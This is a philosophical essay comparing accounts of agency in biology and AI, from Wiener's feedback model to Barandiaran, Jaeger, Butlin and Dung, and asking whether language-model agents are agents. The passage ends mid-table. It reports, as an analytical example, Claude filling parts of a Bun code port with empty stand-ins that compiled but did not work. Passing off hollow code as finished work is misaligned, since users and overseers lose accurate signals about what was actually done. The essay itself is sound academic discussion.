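If agents must produce and maintain themselves, few machines are agents, but many philosophers and scientists reject this requirement. Some think a system's behaviour shows whether it has goals, regardless of its origin, while others look to the history that gave the system its goals. Still others doubt that there is an answer until an observer has decided how to view the system. Some of these accounts make it easy to imagine a highly competent system without agency, while others make the idea almost contradictory.

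### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to connect purpose with negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between the current state of affairs and a target state.

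Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified behaviour by considering only what goes into an object and what comes out, deliberately leaving aside what is inside it. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo that homes in on its target is purposeful in this sense. A clock isn't, although people make clocks for a purpose, because its hands are not moving towards any final position.

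Purposeful behaviour, they argued, needs signals from the goal at some point, and the more effective kind uses them continuously. Suppose a machine at position *x* corrects a fraction *k* of its distance from a target *g* at every step:

*x*<sub>t+1</sub> = *x*<sub>t</sub> + *k*(*g* − *x*<sub>t</sub>)

Each step then multiplies the remaining error by 1 − *k*. If *k* is 0.5, the error halves each time. If *k* is 1.5, the machine overshoots but still settles on the target. If *k* is 2.5, each overshoot is 1.5 times as large as the last, so the machine swings further and further from the target. Rosenblueth and colleagues described this failure without the algebra and compared it to cerebellar disease, in which a patient lifting a glass of water to the mouth swings it more and more widely until the water spills. The purpose is clear in such cases even though the system doesn't achieve it.

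On Rosenblueth and colleagues' account, a thermostat, a bacterium and a language-model agent working through compiler errors all count as purposeful. They would have accepted this, since they held that the same analysis applies to machines and organisms, however complex the behaviour. But their definition depends heavily on the words "may be interpreted", which they conceded were vague, and some of their other classifications are odd. Taylor (1950) noted in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that a motionless object would count as behaving if other objects moved around it. A soaring bird is passive on their scheme because it takes its energy from the wind, so it can't be purposeful even if it is hunting.

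### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel kept the emphasis on behaviour but described it more generally. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) write that a goal-directed system shows persistence, meaning it tends to return to its path after something knocks it off, and plasticity, meaning it tends to find that path from many starting points. Their example is a dung beetle leaving a dung pile with a ball that other beetles might steal. It keeps to its course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand, and it gets away from the pile wherever it starts. It steers by polarised light in the sky, and beetles could not find their way when researchers fitted them with shields that blocked the view overhead.

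Plenty of things with no obvious goal pass this test. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) point out in *Biological agency* that multicellular organisms tend persistently towards death, yet nobody thinks dying is their goal. Nagel tried to exclude cases like the marble by requiring that the disturbance and the correction can vary independently. The marble fails this requirement because its displacement fixes the force that pulls it back. A room with a thermostat meets it, since somebody can disconnect the sensor and the room will then cool without any correction. It is less clear that the requirement excludes death, which can happen in many independent ways.

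Babcock and McShea accept that a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it towards the bottom, but they deny that it is an agent, because it controls no part of itself. For them, agency depends on whether the guidance comes from inside the system. A swimmer carried away from the shore by a rip current isn't acting, but someone who swims out to escape noisy children is, because the wants that direct the muscles are parts of the swimmer. They consider *E. coli* "at least somewhat agential" because it controls its flagella, and they attribute more agency to systems with more internal levels of control. A thermostat would presumably rank very low. For a language-model agent, the result depends on whether the user's instruction, which becomes part of the text the model works from, counts as part of the system.

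Imitation is a problem for any account based on behaviour. A program that looked up each move in an enormous table could behave like a system that steers, at least in the situations the table covered. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that inferring agency only from behaviour makes behaviour the working definition of agency, and systems with quite different internal processes get the same label. Some AI researchers therefore add internal conditions. The definition in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires, among other things, that a system be able to represent how its actions relate to outcomes, which a thermostat can't do.

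### Ends that come from selection or learning

A heart pumps blood and also generates pressure waves, but only pumping seems to be its function. The selected-effects account of function, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in the 1980s, attributes this difference to the heart's history of selection. As *Rethinking Biological Functions* explains, people have the hearts they have because selection favoured ancestors whose hearts pumped well. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, so the account allows for malfunction. *Teleological Notions in Biology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists a traditional worry that a purpose would have to act backwards from the future. The selected-effects account avoids this because it explains functions by past effects.

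A heart has a function but doesn't pursue a goal, so a historical account of agency must require both that selection supplied the system's goal and that the system has some ability to pursue it. *E. coli* meets both conditions. A thermostat can pursue a temperature, but that goal comes from its designer, not from selection.

Fred Dretske's account is more demanding. He held that the meaning of an internal state can explain what an animal does only through a certain kind of learning, and that a creature with only fixed responses is not fully an agent. For example, a bird that eats a foul-tasting butterfly later avoids similar ones. The sight of those wings now controls its movements because, in the bird's own past, they went with a bad taste. Natural selection explains why there are bacteria that swim towards sugar, but each bacterium swims as it does because of a mechanism it inherited, and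 the meaning of its internal signals plays no part in the explanation.

Training could fill the role that selection and learning have in these accounts. In the usual method, gradient descent, software repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers in the direction that would have reduced its errors on recent examples. The resulting numbers are there because of their past effects. Training changes a single system without producing offspring, so it resembles Dretske's learning more than natural selection. A trained network's goals could be its own even though developers decide what counts as an error, just as a retriever's urge to fetch seems to be its own even though breeders decide which dogs to breed.

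If training does confer ends, they may be modest. Training on text alone selects for accurate prediction of the next token, and a network could have that function just as a heart has the function of pumping. Reinforcement learning on long tasks selects for finishing them, which is much closer to a goal. Millikan's theory also covers goals that never came up in training. A chameleon's skin may produce a pattern that no chameleon has displayed before, but the pattern has the derived function of matching its background, because selection favoured the mechanism that produces matches. By the same reasoning, a model trained to follow instructions could acquire the derived function of translating Bun into Rust as soon as someone asks.

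However, a system's history often doesn't determine which end selection favoured. Frogs snap at flies and also at other small, dark, moving things. Most of those things were edible insects in the frogs' past, so a tendency to catch insects and a tendency to catch dark specks would have worked equally well. Similarly, if code that compiled during a model's training nearly always worked, the model's history doesn't determine whether it is for producing code that compiles or code that works. The difference shows only when code compiles but doesn't work, as happened when Claude filled parts of Bun with empty stand-ins.

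Historical accounts also have the strange consequence that an exact copy of *E. coli*, assembled by chemists from raw materials, would have no ends because it would have no ancestors. It would still swim up a sugar gradient just as the original does. Defenders usually accept this consequence, but the distinction makes no difference to a system's behaviour, so anyone trying to predict that behaviour has little reason to care about it.

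### Goals in an environment

Denis Walsh developed the ecological account of agency, and Fulda defends it in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*. On this account, agency belongs to the pattern that a system and its surroundings form together. A goal is a state that a system reliably reaches and keeps by favouring some of its possible responses (its repertoire) over others. Which responses it favours depends on its affordances, the ways its surroundings help or hinder it.

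On Fulda's account, to say that a system did φ in order to achieve ψ is to say that it would have done a different action, φ\*, if ψ had required it. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left because the gazelle does, and it would have turned right if the gazelle had. A description of the cheetah's nerves and muscles explains how it turned left, but Fulda thinks only the goal explains why different movements would have served the same chase in different circumstances.

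Fulda uses this to criticise accounts based on self-maintenance. On those accounts, a cell ought to swim towards sugar because it would otherwise cease to exist. Fulda replies that this describes what causes the cell to persist but leaves out what it would do if its usual means were unavailable. A robust system may have several ways to reach a goal, so none of them is strictly necessary for survival. Fulda also thinks these accounts give the wrong list of goals. An animal that lunges at an insect and misses has failed but doesn't die, and an organism can malfunction for a long time and go on existing.

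The missed insect counts against closure of constraints alone, but much less against Di Paolo's adaptivity, which allows that a hungry animal can be doing badly while still far from death. The point about alternative means is stronger, because self-maintenance may explain why sugar matters to the cell, but showing that the cell is pursuing sugar also requires a fact about the cell's flexibility.

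The ecological account has a gap of its own, as Fulda admits. It defines goals, repertoires and affordances in terms of one another and doesn't specify any physical arrangement that an agent must have. Fulda's answer is to compare agency to viscosity. Honey, water and milk resist flow to different degrees, and physicists can study how they flow without describing each molecule. Biologists could likewise identify agency by its pattern of behaviour and then use closure of constraints to explain how cells produce that pattern, without making closure part of the definition. (Walsh's own programme is more ambitious. Buskell and Currie (2017), in *Forces, friction and fractionation*, describe it as a radical reconfiguration of the metaphysics of life, but one can accept the account of goals without it.)

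Fulda's comparison of agency with viscosity makes it hard to exclude machines. Fulda says that thermostats and guided missiles have only derivative goals because their designers chose them. But a synthetic oil is exactly as viscous as a natural one that flows in the same way. If agency is a pattern of behaviour in that sense, it shouldn't matter who set the goal, and a language-model agent that finds new means when the old ones fail would have as good a claim to agency as a bacterium. Its claim might even be better, because Fulda only supposes that a bacterium whose usual pathway failed would use another part of its repertoire. A mutant that kept swimming in the wrong direction would be evidence against this. To exclude machines, Fulda has to add a condition about where goals come from that isn't part of the pattern of behaviour.

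### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett makes prediction the test of agency. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed. From the intentional stance, one works out what it ought to do, given its goals and information, and predicts that it will do that.

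The design stance is good enough for a thermostat, because "it switches on below 19 degrees" covers nearly everything it does. Treating a bacterium as seeking sugar helps a little more, and treating a language-model agent as pursuing a goal helps a lot. Nobody can work out the agent's next command by hand from its billions of parameters, but someone who knows that it is trying to get a test to pass can often make a decent guess.

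Sceptics reply that this tells us about the observer. People once credited ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned users' own statements back into questions, with understanding them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that such attributions can come from the observer's habits and need not reflect any ability in the system. But it also reports that the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever observed that the impression of understanding quickly disappears with ELIZA and persists with language models. Dennett can treat this as a difference between the systems. The intentional stance stops working for ELIZA after a few exchanges, and if it keeps making good predictions about another system, that system's behaviour presumably has a real pattern.

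A harder problem is that the usefulness of a stance depends on what else the observer can do. A being that could calculate the path of every atom would never need to mention goals, and engineers would need to mention them less as they came to understand a model's internal workings. Yet it would be strange if a system stopped being an agent because someone had found out how it works.

### Agency relative to a frame

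Abel, Barreto and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, extend this sort of worry to every part of the definition of agency in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They start from the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues but treat adaptation as a separate, fourth condition. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the observer has to make, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

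An observer must first draw a boundary between the agent and its environment. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from Niels Bohr and ask whether a stick is part of the person using it. The same question arises for a program that learns with a neural network. The boundary could enclose the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. The program's best policy can change with the boundary.

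The system must also be the source of its action. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the source seems to be the ball and its operator, whereas a bird that flaps its wings seems to be the source of its own movement. Making this contrast precise requires a causal model. Following earlier work by Zachary Kenton and others, Abel and colleagues argue that whether such a model contains an agent depends on which variables the modeller includes.

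Their argument about goals uses a result from inverse reinforcement learning, which aims to infer a system's reward from its behaviour. If the reward is always zero, every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal, so any behaviour is consistent with that reward. Less trivially, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock behaves as if its goal were to roll downhill. To rule out such goals, an observer needs another principle, such as a preference for simple rewards or Dennett's test of usefulness.

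Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count as adaptation. A policy that gives different actions for different inputs looks adaptive if changes in its actions count. But the policy is a fixed function that always gives the same action for the same input, so it never adapts if only changes to the function count.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof to later work. They also call the choices "arbitrary", but their arguments don't establish this.

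### Whether the choice is arbitrary

In physics, whether a train is moving depends on the frame of reference, but once someone picks the platform as the frame, the answer is fixed. Some facts, such as whether two trains will collide, are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues show that whether a system is an agent can depend on the frame, but for rocks and cats the answer may still be the same in every frame anyone has a reason to use.

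Adaptation is the easiest case. Responding to an input is different from changing how one responds, and an ordinary thermostat does only the first. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who held that the important question is what a system is adaptive to. "Adaptive" is therefore incomplete in the way "taller" is, and once someone specifies what a system should be adaptive to, whether it is adaptive is a matter of fact.

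Experiments can reduce the number of possible goals. If someone turns the dial, a working thermostat follows the new setting, while the broken one stays at 20 degrees. If a plank blocks the rock's path, the rock stays where it is. Even the zero reward can be tested in a sense, because if a reward-seeking system turns down a small extra reward for stopping its task, its original reward can't have been zero. Abel and colleagues themselves say that behaviour leaves the reward undetermined "without intervention". Intervention removes most of the implausible candidates, though it won't always leave only one.

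Self-production would help most in drawing the boundary between an agent and its environment. A cell makes its membrane whether or not anyone observes it. This seems to settle whether the stick is part of the agent, since the body renews its skin but not the stick. Barandiaran and colleagues' argument from an endless regress of observers, which *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats, is less useful here. It shows at most that some individuals exist without anyone having to pick them out, and it doesn't help find them.

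Self-production narrows the possible boundaries of a system to a few, but doesn't always leave just one. The cells in a human body each maintain a membrane, so they are candidates as well as the body. The body also houses gut bacteria that it feeds and that help to feed it, and whether they fall inside its boundary depends on how much mutual dependence one requires and over what period. Abel and colleagues could also call self-production a frame, since somebody had to propose it as the criterion. But zoologists also had to decide to classify mammals partly by their milk, and that doesn't make whales mammals only from a certain point of view.

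It is harder to say where a software agent begins and ends, because nothing in it produces a boundary. In the Bun port, the system could be the stored model, one running copy of it, the whole set of loops, or the loops together with Sumner. Only the last chose its own targets. An engineer may have a good reason to prefer one boundary, for instance that it encloses everything that must be switched off to stop the work. But that reason depends on what the engineer wants to know or do, so Abel and colleagues are closer to being right about AI agents than about bacteria.

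### Four meanings of "agent"

Some of these disputes are partly about words. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha distinguishes four concepts of an agent:

- A minimal agent does things, as opposed to having things happen to it. A rat that moves its paw to a lever is doing something, but if a scientist moves the paw, the rat isn't.
- An intelligent agent, in the sense of AI textbooks, senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response.
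- A rational agent, as economists use the term, makes consistent choices, so that it behaves as if it were maximising some quantity.
- An intentional agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions.

A thermostat and *E. coli* are both intelligent agents in this sense, but neither is plausibly an intentional agent. A language-model agent is clearly an intelligent agent, and it is a rational agent to the extent that its choices are consistent. Whether it is an intentional agent depends on what beliefs and desires are. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

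None of the four concepts includes having ends of one's own. Okasha suggests that this is why none of them captures what is distinctive about organisms. Barandiaran is using another concept of agency when he describes current AI as intelligence without agency, so an engineer who replies that AI agents use tools and complete tasks hasn't contradicted him.

Okasha also separates the claim that organisms are agents from the practice of treating them as if they were. A biologist can make good predictions by saying that an animal tries to leave as many descendants as possible, without supposing that the animal has any such aim. *Concepts of agency in biology*, a post on the forum LessWrong that applies these distinctions to AI alignment, recommends that people say why they are bringing in agency. This would help because an as-if description can be used to forecast a system's behaviour, but not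 to find out whether the system has a stake in the outcome.

### The dispute over a research programme

DiFrisco and Gawne think that biologists would do better without the concept of agency. They reject the idea that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection explain. They attribute this idea to the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and to Walsh, among others. In organisms without complex nervous systems, they argue, goal-directedness is simply adaptation. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically that they die shortly after the breeding season. The only way to find out whether this is adaptive is to see whether the males that do it have more offspring, even if it looks self-destructive to an observer.

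They say much the same about choice. The switch *E. coli* can make from digesting glucose to digesting lactose can be called a decision, but the bacterium is also a system with two stable states, and certain chemical mixtures that nobody regards as agents switch between stable states too. Saying that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing it does not help either, because that explanation would be equally available whatever the details of the process, and it does not help predict when healing will go wrong.

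In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball replies that the critics have made a category error. He argues that agency is a phenomenon for biologists to explain, like photosynthesis or the melting of ice, and not an alternative to mechanisms. Biologists still use the word "photosynthesis" even though light absorption and electron transfers account for every instance of it. Natural selection explains why hares flee from foxes, but it doesn't predict which way a particular hare will turn. Ball hopes that a theory of agency would show how animals combine hunger, danger and terrain into a decision. He agrees that goals have an evolutionary origin but denies that this makes them unreal. For example, cells correct errors when they copy DNA, and something can only be an error relative to a standard.

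Sultan told Quanta Magazine that DiFrisco and Gawne had misunderstood the proposal. On her account, biological agency is a physical outcome of natural processes and involves no conscious desire. In 2022 she, Moczek and Walsh defined it as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to its conditions. She thinks biologists can test whether it exists.

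Ball is right that a phenomenon doesn't stop being real when someone finds its mechanism. But the complaint about a research programme still holds, and Ball concedes in Quanta Magazine that no proper theory of agency exists yet. One of Ball's examples also illustrates the danger the critics had in mind. Ball describes a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, as pursuing its prey with a goal just as a fox pursues a hare. Phages can't propel themselves and drift until they bump into a host, so there is no pursuit to explain.

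DiFrisco and Gawne set aside accounts that define agency by how a cell's parts maintain one another. They argue that agency in those accounts is a label for processes that biologists can explain without it, so the notion is dispensable. That may be true within cell biology, but the label is more useful for comparing cells with machines, because it marks a difference between a bacterium and a thermostat that descriptions of feedback leave out.

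### Which accounts leave room for competence without agency

The accounts differ on whether thermostats and bacteria are agents, and even more on whether a system could be highly competent without being one.

| Account | Thermostat | *E. coli* | Language-model agent | Could a highly competent system lack agency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, or persistence and plasticity | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed when it corrects its errors | Only where success needs no correction |
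| Ends from natural selection | Borrowed end | Has ends | Perhaps, if training counts as selection | Yes |
| Ends from learning | No | No | Perhaps, if training counts as learning | Yes, if its abilities are built in |
| Ecological | Derivative goal | Agent | Unclear | Yes, if designers' goals don't count |
| Intentional stance | Barely | Slightly | Yes | Hardly, if its competence is broad |

If agents must produce and maintain themselves, a system can easily be competent without being an agent, because doing a task well doesn't generally require a machine to make its own parts. The ecological account implies the same for AI, as long as goals that come from designers are merely derivative. If agency depends only on the pattern of behaviour, nearly the opposite follows, because a competent system is one that finds suitable means in varied conditions.

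Historical accounts leave open, in principle, the possibility of a highly adaptive system without goal-directed agency, because engineers could write a competent program by hand. Machine learning leaves less room for this, because training preserves whatever worked, so every trained network would have a function. But a function is not enough for a goal, and a very accurate translation network might have a function in the way that a heart does, without steering towards anything.

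On the behavioural accounts, competence and goal-directedness are nearly the same by definition, since both are a matter of coping with changing conditions. They differ only where a system can succeed without correcting itself along the way, as a calculator does. On such an account, the claim that all highly adaptive systems are goal-directed therefore mostly reflects a choice of words. The interesting question is how many difficult tasks a system can do without such correction, and the answer doesn't follow from any definition.

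Dennett's test, which is based on how we predict a system's behavior, gives a similar result. We can predict what a narrow device will do from its design. But a system that does well in situations nobody listed in advance is hard to predict without asking what it is trying to achieve, so by this test it will almost always count as an agent. The exception would be a system that people understood well enough to predict its behavior in new situations without mentioning a goal.

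## Arguments over whether AI systems meet the biological conditions

The biological standard defines an agent as an individual that maintains itself, is the source of its interactions, and follows norms that come from its own organisation. Hardly anyone thinks that today's language models fully meet this standard. People disagree about which parts the models fail, whether engineers could supply what is missing, and whether it is the right standard for machines.

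### Language models and the three conditions

Barandiaran, who helped to write the three conditions in 2009, applied them to language models with the philosopher Lola Almendros in *Transforming Agency* (2024). They concede that whether these models are agents depends on one's theory of mind. If having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, language models easily count as agents. A model can infer from a weather report that you should take an umbrella, and it hardly matters that it has never seen rain, since you haven't seen today's rain either when you read the forecast. Barandiaran and Almendros reject this theory because it lets almost any output count as an action. They say that reaching for a bicycle is an action but being blown towards one by the wind is not.

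On individuality, they find it hard even to say what the individual would be. It might be the text being processed, the transformer (the type of network behind most language models), which is a fixed set of operations applied to whatever text comes in, or the hardware, which works the same way whether or not it is processing language. None of these produces or repairs itself, as a bacterium does when it turns some of the sugar it absorbs into more bacterium, and people have to keep all of them going. The model's activity doesn't change the model either. Its parameters stay fixed after training, and a conversation changes only the text that the surrounding software feeds back in. Claude's parameters, for example, were the same after 11 days of translating Bun as at the start.

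Models fail the normativity condition for a related reason. Developers choose the measure of error that training reduces, and the model doesn't break down if it later answers badly. Barandiaran and Almendros also argue that models show no sense of failure, because they can often find mistakes in their earlier output when asked but don't notice them otherwise. This evidence has become weaker, and they note that developers now build planning and self-checking into "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. But their conclusion doesn't depend on this evidence, because a system can find errors unprompted and still apply a standard set by someone else, as a spellchecker does.

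They think language models partly meet the remaining condition, interactional asymmetry. A bare model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and they compare the way it then produces its next output to a ball rolling down a slope. However, each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the model changes what it is responding to, as if the ball could reshape the slope as it rolled.

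Engineers build scaffolds that give language models longer memories, planning routines, self-evaluation, tools, and other copies of themselves to work with. A system that can install a program or open a connection changes the conditions under which it will act next, and so meets the 2009 definition's condition for being the source of an interaction. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to stay on course. But Shelby has a body to keep alive and something he wants, which his notes only help him pursue. Barandiaran and Almendros see nothing in a scaffolded model that would fill the same role as that body or that desire.

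### Automata with borrowed purposes

If language models aren't agents, we need some other description of what they are. Barandiaran and Almendros start by distinguishing operations from actions, and use "task" as a neutral word for both. An operation is a sequence of events that someone can interpret as leading to an end state, while the purpose of an action comes from the agent that performs it. Adding up a bill is an operation when a calculator does it and an action when a waiter does.

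An automaton carries out operations without human help but doesn't set its own norms. Barandiaran and Almendros call a chatbot an "interlocutor automaton" and a library that talks. They describe its output as purpose-structured because people wrote the training text, such as recipes and bug reports, to get things done, and the model reproduces the structure their purposes gave it. The output is also purpose-bounded, because later training keeps it within limits that people find acceptable. Unlike older automata, a language model can take a goal stated in ordinary language and judge, at least partly, whether a result matches it.

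They then ask whether a system could complete long tasks efficiently and automatically without genuine agency, and leave the question open. When they wrote, language-model agents did much worse than people on tests of such tasks, partly because errors accumulate without supervision. They imagine a system that is 98 per cent accurate at baking and leaves a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.98, a job that needs 50 steps succeeds about 36 per cent of the time (0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.36).

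The Bun port had far more than 50 steps, and it worked because the loops kept finding errors and sending them back for repair. It is implausible that the system acquired norms of its own in the process. So agency, as Barandiaran and Almendros define it, is not necessary for at least some long and difficult tasks. The port did need a system that kept steering towards passing tests, which is goal-directedness, but their conditions for agency require much more than that.

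### Jaeger's differences between organisms and algorithms

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that no purely algorithmic system can be a true agent, however large it becomes and even if engineers put it in a robot. His argument rests on three differences between organisms and algorithms: organisms make themselves, they don't separate hardware from software, and they live in what Jaeger calls a large world.

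Jaeger thinks goals come from self-manufacture. An organism's primary goal is to go on existing, which nobody gave it, whereas an algorithm always serves the purposes of whoever supplied its instructions and data. Jaeger concedes that programmers can imitate the circular organisation of a cell, for instance with programs whose operations redefine the program's own rules. But developers don't build current AI systems this way, and adding parameters brings them no closer. Jaeger also thinks any such simulation would leave out some of what an organism can do.

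Computers are deliberately designed with hardware separate from software so that one machine can run many programs. Cells have no such separation. Genes specify the enzymes that read them, and these enzymes work only after folding into the right shape, which depends on chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains and no gene specifies. Jaeger argues that an algorithm would have to grow its own hardware for its own purposes to close this gap. Putting it in a robot isn't enough, in his view, because designers still have to supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program.

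Jaeger adds that an algorithm spends no energy on persisting, and that people can store, erase and reload it without affecting its performance. Being storable is weak evidence that something lacks goals, however. Microbiologists keep *E. coli* in freezers for years and then revive it, and nobody concludes that the thawed cells have lost their goals. Unlike a running program, a thawed cell has to work to stay intact. This part of the argument therefore seems to depend more on this precariousness than on the separation of hardware from software.

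The distinction between large and small worlds comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, every problem has a definite starting point, target and set of steps to search through, as in chess. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, so an organism must work out what is relevant before it has a problem to solve. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this in general, because searching for what is relevant requires a well-defined range of possibilities, and defining that range already requires knowing what is relevant.

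This part of the argument implies limits on what AI systems can do, and those limits haven't held up well. Jaeger lists seven ingredients of general intelligence and holds that AI research deals only with reasoning, problem-solving and some kinds of learning. Using common sense, handling ambiguity and ill-defined situations, creating new representations and setting one's own goals were supposed to be out of reach. Language models now act on vague instructions all the time, and nobody had defined the obstacles in the Bun port beforehand. Part of Jaeger's point stands, since Claude missed what mattered in Sumner's request when it used empty stand-ins, though people make that kind of mistake too.

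Jaeger could reply that a model gets its sense of relevance from the people who wrote its training text. But a bacterium inherits its own, and Jaeger says that even the simplest organism can tell what is relevant because evolution gave it ways to distinguish nutrients from toxins. If evolution can do this for a bacterium, it isn't clear why training couldn't do it for a network. One could answer that nothing is relevant to a network because it doesn't maintain itself. That may be right, but it is the argument from self-manufacture, and the large world adds nothing to it.

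### Whether machine agency belongs to the makers

The biologists Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) argue in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that any agency a machine appears to have comes from outside and reflects the agency of the people who made it. They hold that agency requires at least a cell, and they deny it even to viruses, because a virus has no organisation of its own that could generate behaviour and depends on a host to replicate. Hossaini (2025) records in *Special Issue, “What AI Can Learn from Biology”* that their essay first appeared in 2019, before anyone was running language models in long loops.

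One reason they give is that an organism's functions are inseparable from the particular proteins, membranes and DNA that carry them out, whereas a hammer can be made of anything hard enough. In their view, an AI system couldn't produce the material it is made of, so it couldn't maintain or reproduce itself as a real agent does. They also ask who would evaluate whether an AI's "actions" had succeeded. If the creator does, they argue, the agency belongs to the creator.

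The claim fits a thermostat well. It fits the Bun port less well, because neither Sumner nor Anthropic wanted the empty stand-ins. People caused them through the training and the wording of the request, but a purpose that nobody had can't be an extension of somebody's purpose. Tracing behaviour back to a system's makers therefore doesn't show that they intended it. Human goals also have outside causes, as Jeff Sebo pointed out at the symposium, and we don't usually credit a child's ambitions to the parents.

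The question about evaluation is harder to answer. Sumner judged that the port was going wrong when the stand-ins appeared, but the system had no standard of its own by which they were a failure. The same output would have been a success if Sumner had been satisfied with code that merely compiled, whereas starvation is a failure for a bacterium regardless of anyone's standards.

### Functional accounts of artificial agency

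Many philosophers who write about AI think agency depends on what a system can do and how it learned to do it. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) defends engineers' habit of calling systems trained by reinforcement learning "agents". Supervised learning instead trains a system to match correct answers, such as the right labels for photographs. Both kinds of system learn to produce particular outputs for particular inputs, which Butlin takes to be enough for agency as Dretske conceives it. Butlin thinks agency requires something more, and that only reinforcement learning provides it.

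Reinforcement learning makes systems sensitive to instrumental value. Suppose a treat worth 1 point is within a system's reach and a prize worth 10 points is behind a locked door. Fetching the key earns nothing, so a system that chose by immediate reward would take the treat. In reinforcement learning, the total over the whole episode counts, so fetching the key and then opening the door scores 0 + 10 and beats the treat, and the system can learn to fetch keys. In supervised learning, a photograph-labelling system gets the same next photograph whatever label it gives this one, so it can't learn to do one thing now because of what it makes possible later. As Butlin puts it, reinforcement learning produces systems that exploit the effects of their outputs on their later inputs.

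If Butlin is right, a language model could become an agent partway through its training, when its developers use reinforcement learning to train it on long tasks. Before that, it learns to predict the next word of existing text, which is much like labelling photographs because its predictions don't change the text that follows. During reinforcement learning on long tasks, each command the model issues changes what it sees next.

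Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, doubts that any single boundary will do, and proposes five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is present to some degree in all organisms and in chess programs, but not in pocket calculators.
- Autonomy is the ability to start behaving without somebody's intervention, and at higher levels to learn about the world instead of relying on built-in knowledge.
- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.
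- Planning requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, as in Butlin's account.
- Intentionality is acting for reasons, which in Dung's proposal takes beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons and revise them.

Dung ranks neither organisms nor machines higher overall. A bacterium seeks certain states and affects its surroundings without human help, but it doesn't plan. A reinforcement-learning system playing a video game plans minimally and acts without a prompt, though it affects only a virtual world. ChatGPT without tools lacks even minimal autonomy and efficacy, since it acts only when prompted and produces only text. An ordinary scaffold can add both, so we can infer little about an agent from a verdict on a chatbot built from the same model.

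In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) make a similar point with governance in mind. They give each system a profile with four components: autonomy, efficacy, the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and generality. They don't require a system to have human-like mental states. Autonomy runs from 0, for a system that can act only as its principal dictates, to 5, for one that does everything without oversight, a level they consider undesirable in most circumstances.

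They grade efficacy by combining how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. A system with limited powers in the physical world gets the same grade, 3 out of 5, as one with complete control of a simulation. The same model can therefore have very different profiles depending on its tools. The scheme classifies environments as simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that a human has to turn the system's output into effects. But an agent that deletes a company's database over the internet doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, and neither does much of what language-model agents do.

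Some functional accounts could exclude even the bacterium. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent, natural or artificial, by its ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. *E. coli* compares the present with the recent past, which probably doesn't count as modeling alternatives. A chess program that works through possible moves may well fit this definition better than the cell does.

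### Which premise each side denies

The case against AI agency can be stated as three premises: an agent must have ends of its own, such ends come only from an organisation that maintains itself and would otherwise decay, and current AI systems have no such organisation. If all three are true, current AI systems are not agents.

Butlin, Dung, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel can accept that AI systems don't maintain themselves, because they deny that an agent needs ends of its own in the biological sense. Someone who thinks that training gives a system ends, as natural selection does, instead denies that ends come only from self-maintenance. Barandiaran and Almendros can accept everything Butlin says about how reinforcement learning works, but they deny that reinforcement learning is sufficient for agency, because developers choose the reward and the system's continuation doesn't depend on it.

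Most of the disagreement isn't about how machines will behave. Jaeger is an exception, because he infers from AI systems' lack of agency that they can't be generally intelligent. Their behavior could prove that inference wrong. Barandiaran and Almendros, by contrast, describe language models as collective intelligence without agency, a view that is compatible with any level of performance.

### Harder cases

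It is easy to argue that a chatbot that waits for prompts and forgets everything fails the biological conditions. But engineers can remove these limitations one at a time, which raises the question of how far each change would go toward meeting them. The table scores the conditions separately, though on a strict reading of the 2009 account, a system that fails the individuality condition can't meet the other two.

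| System | An individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
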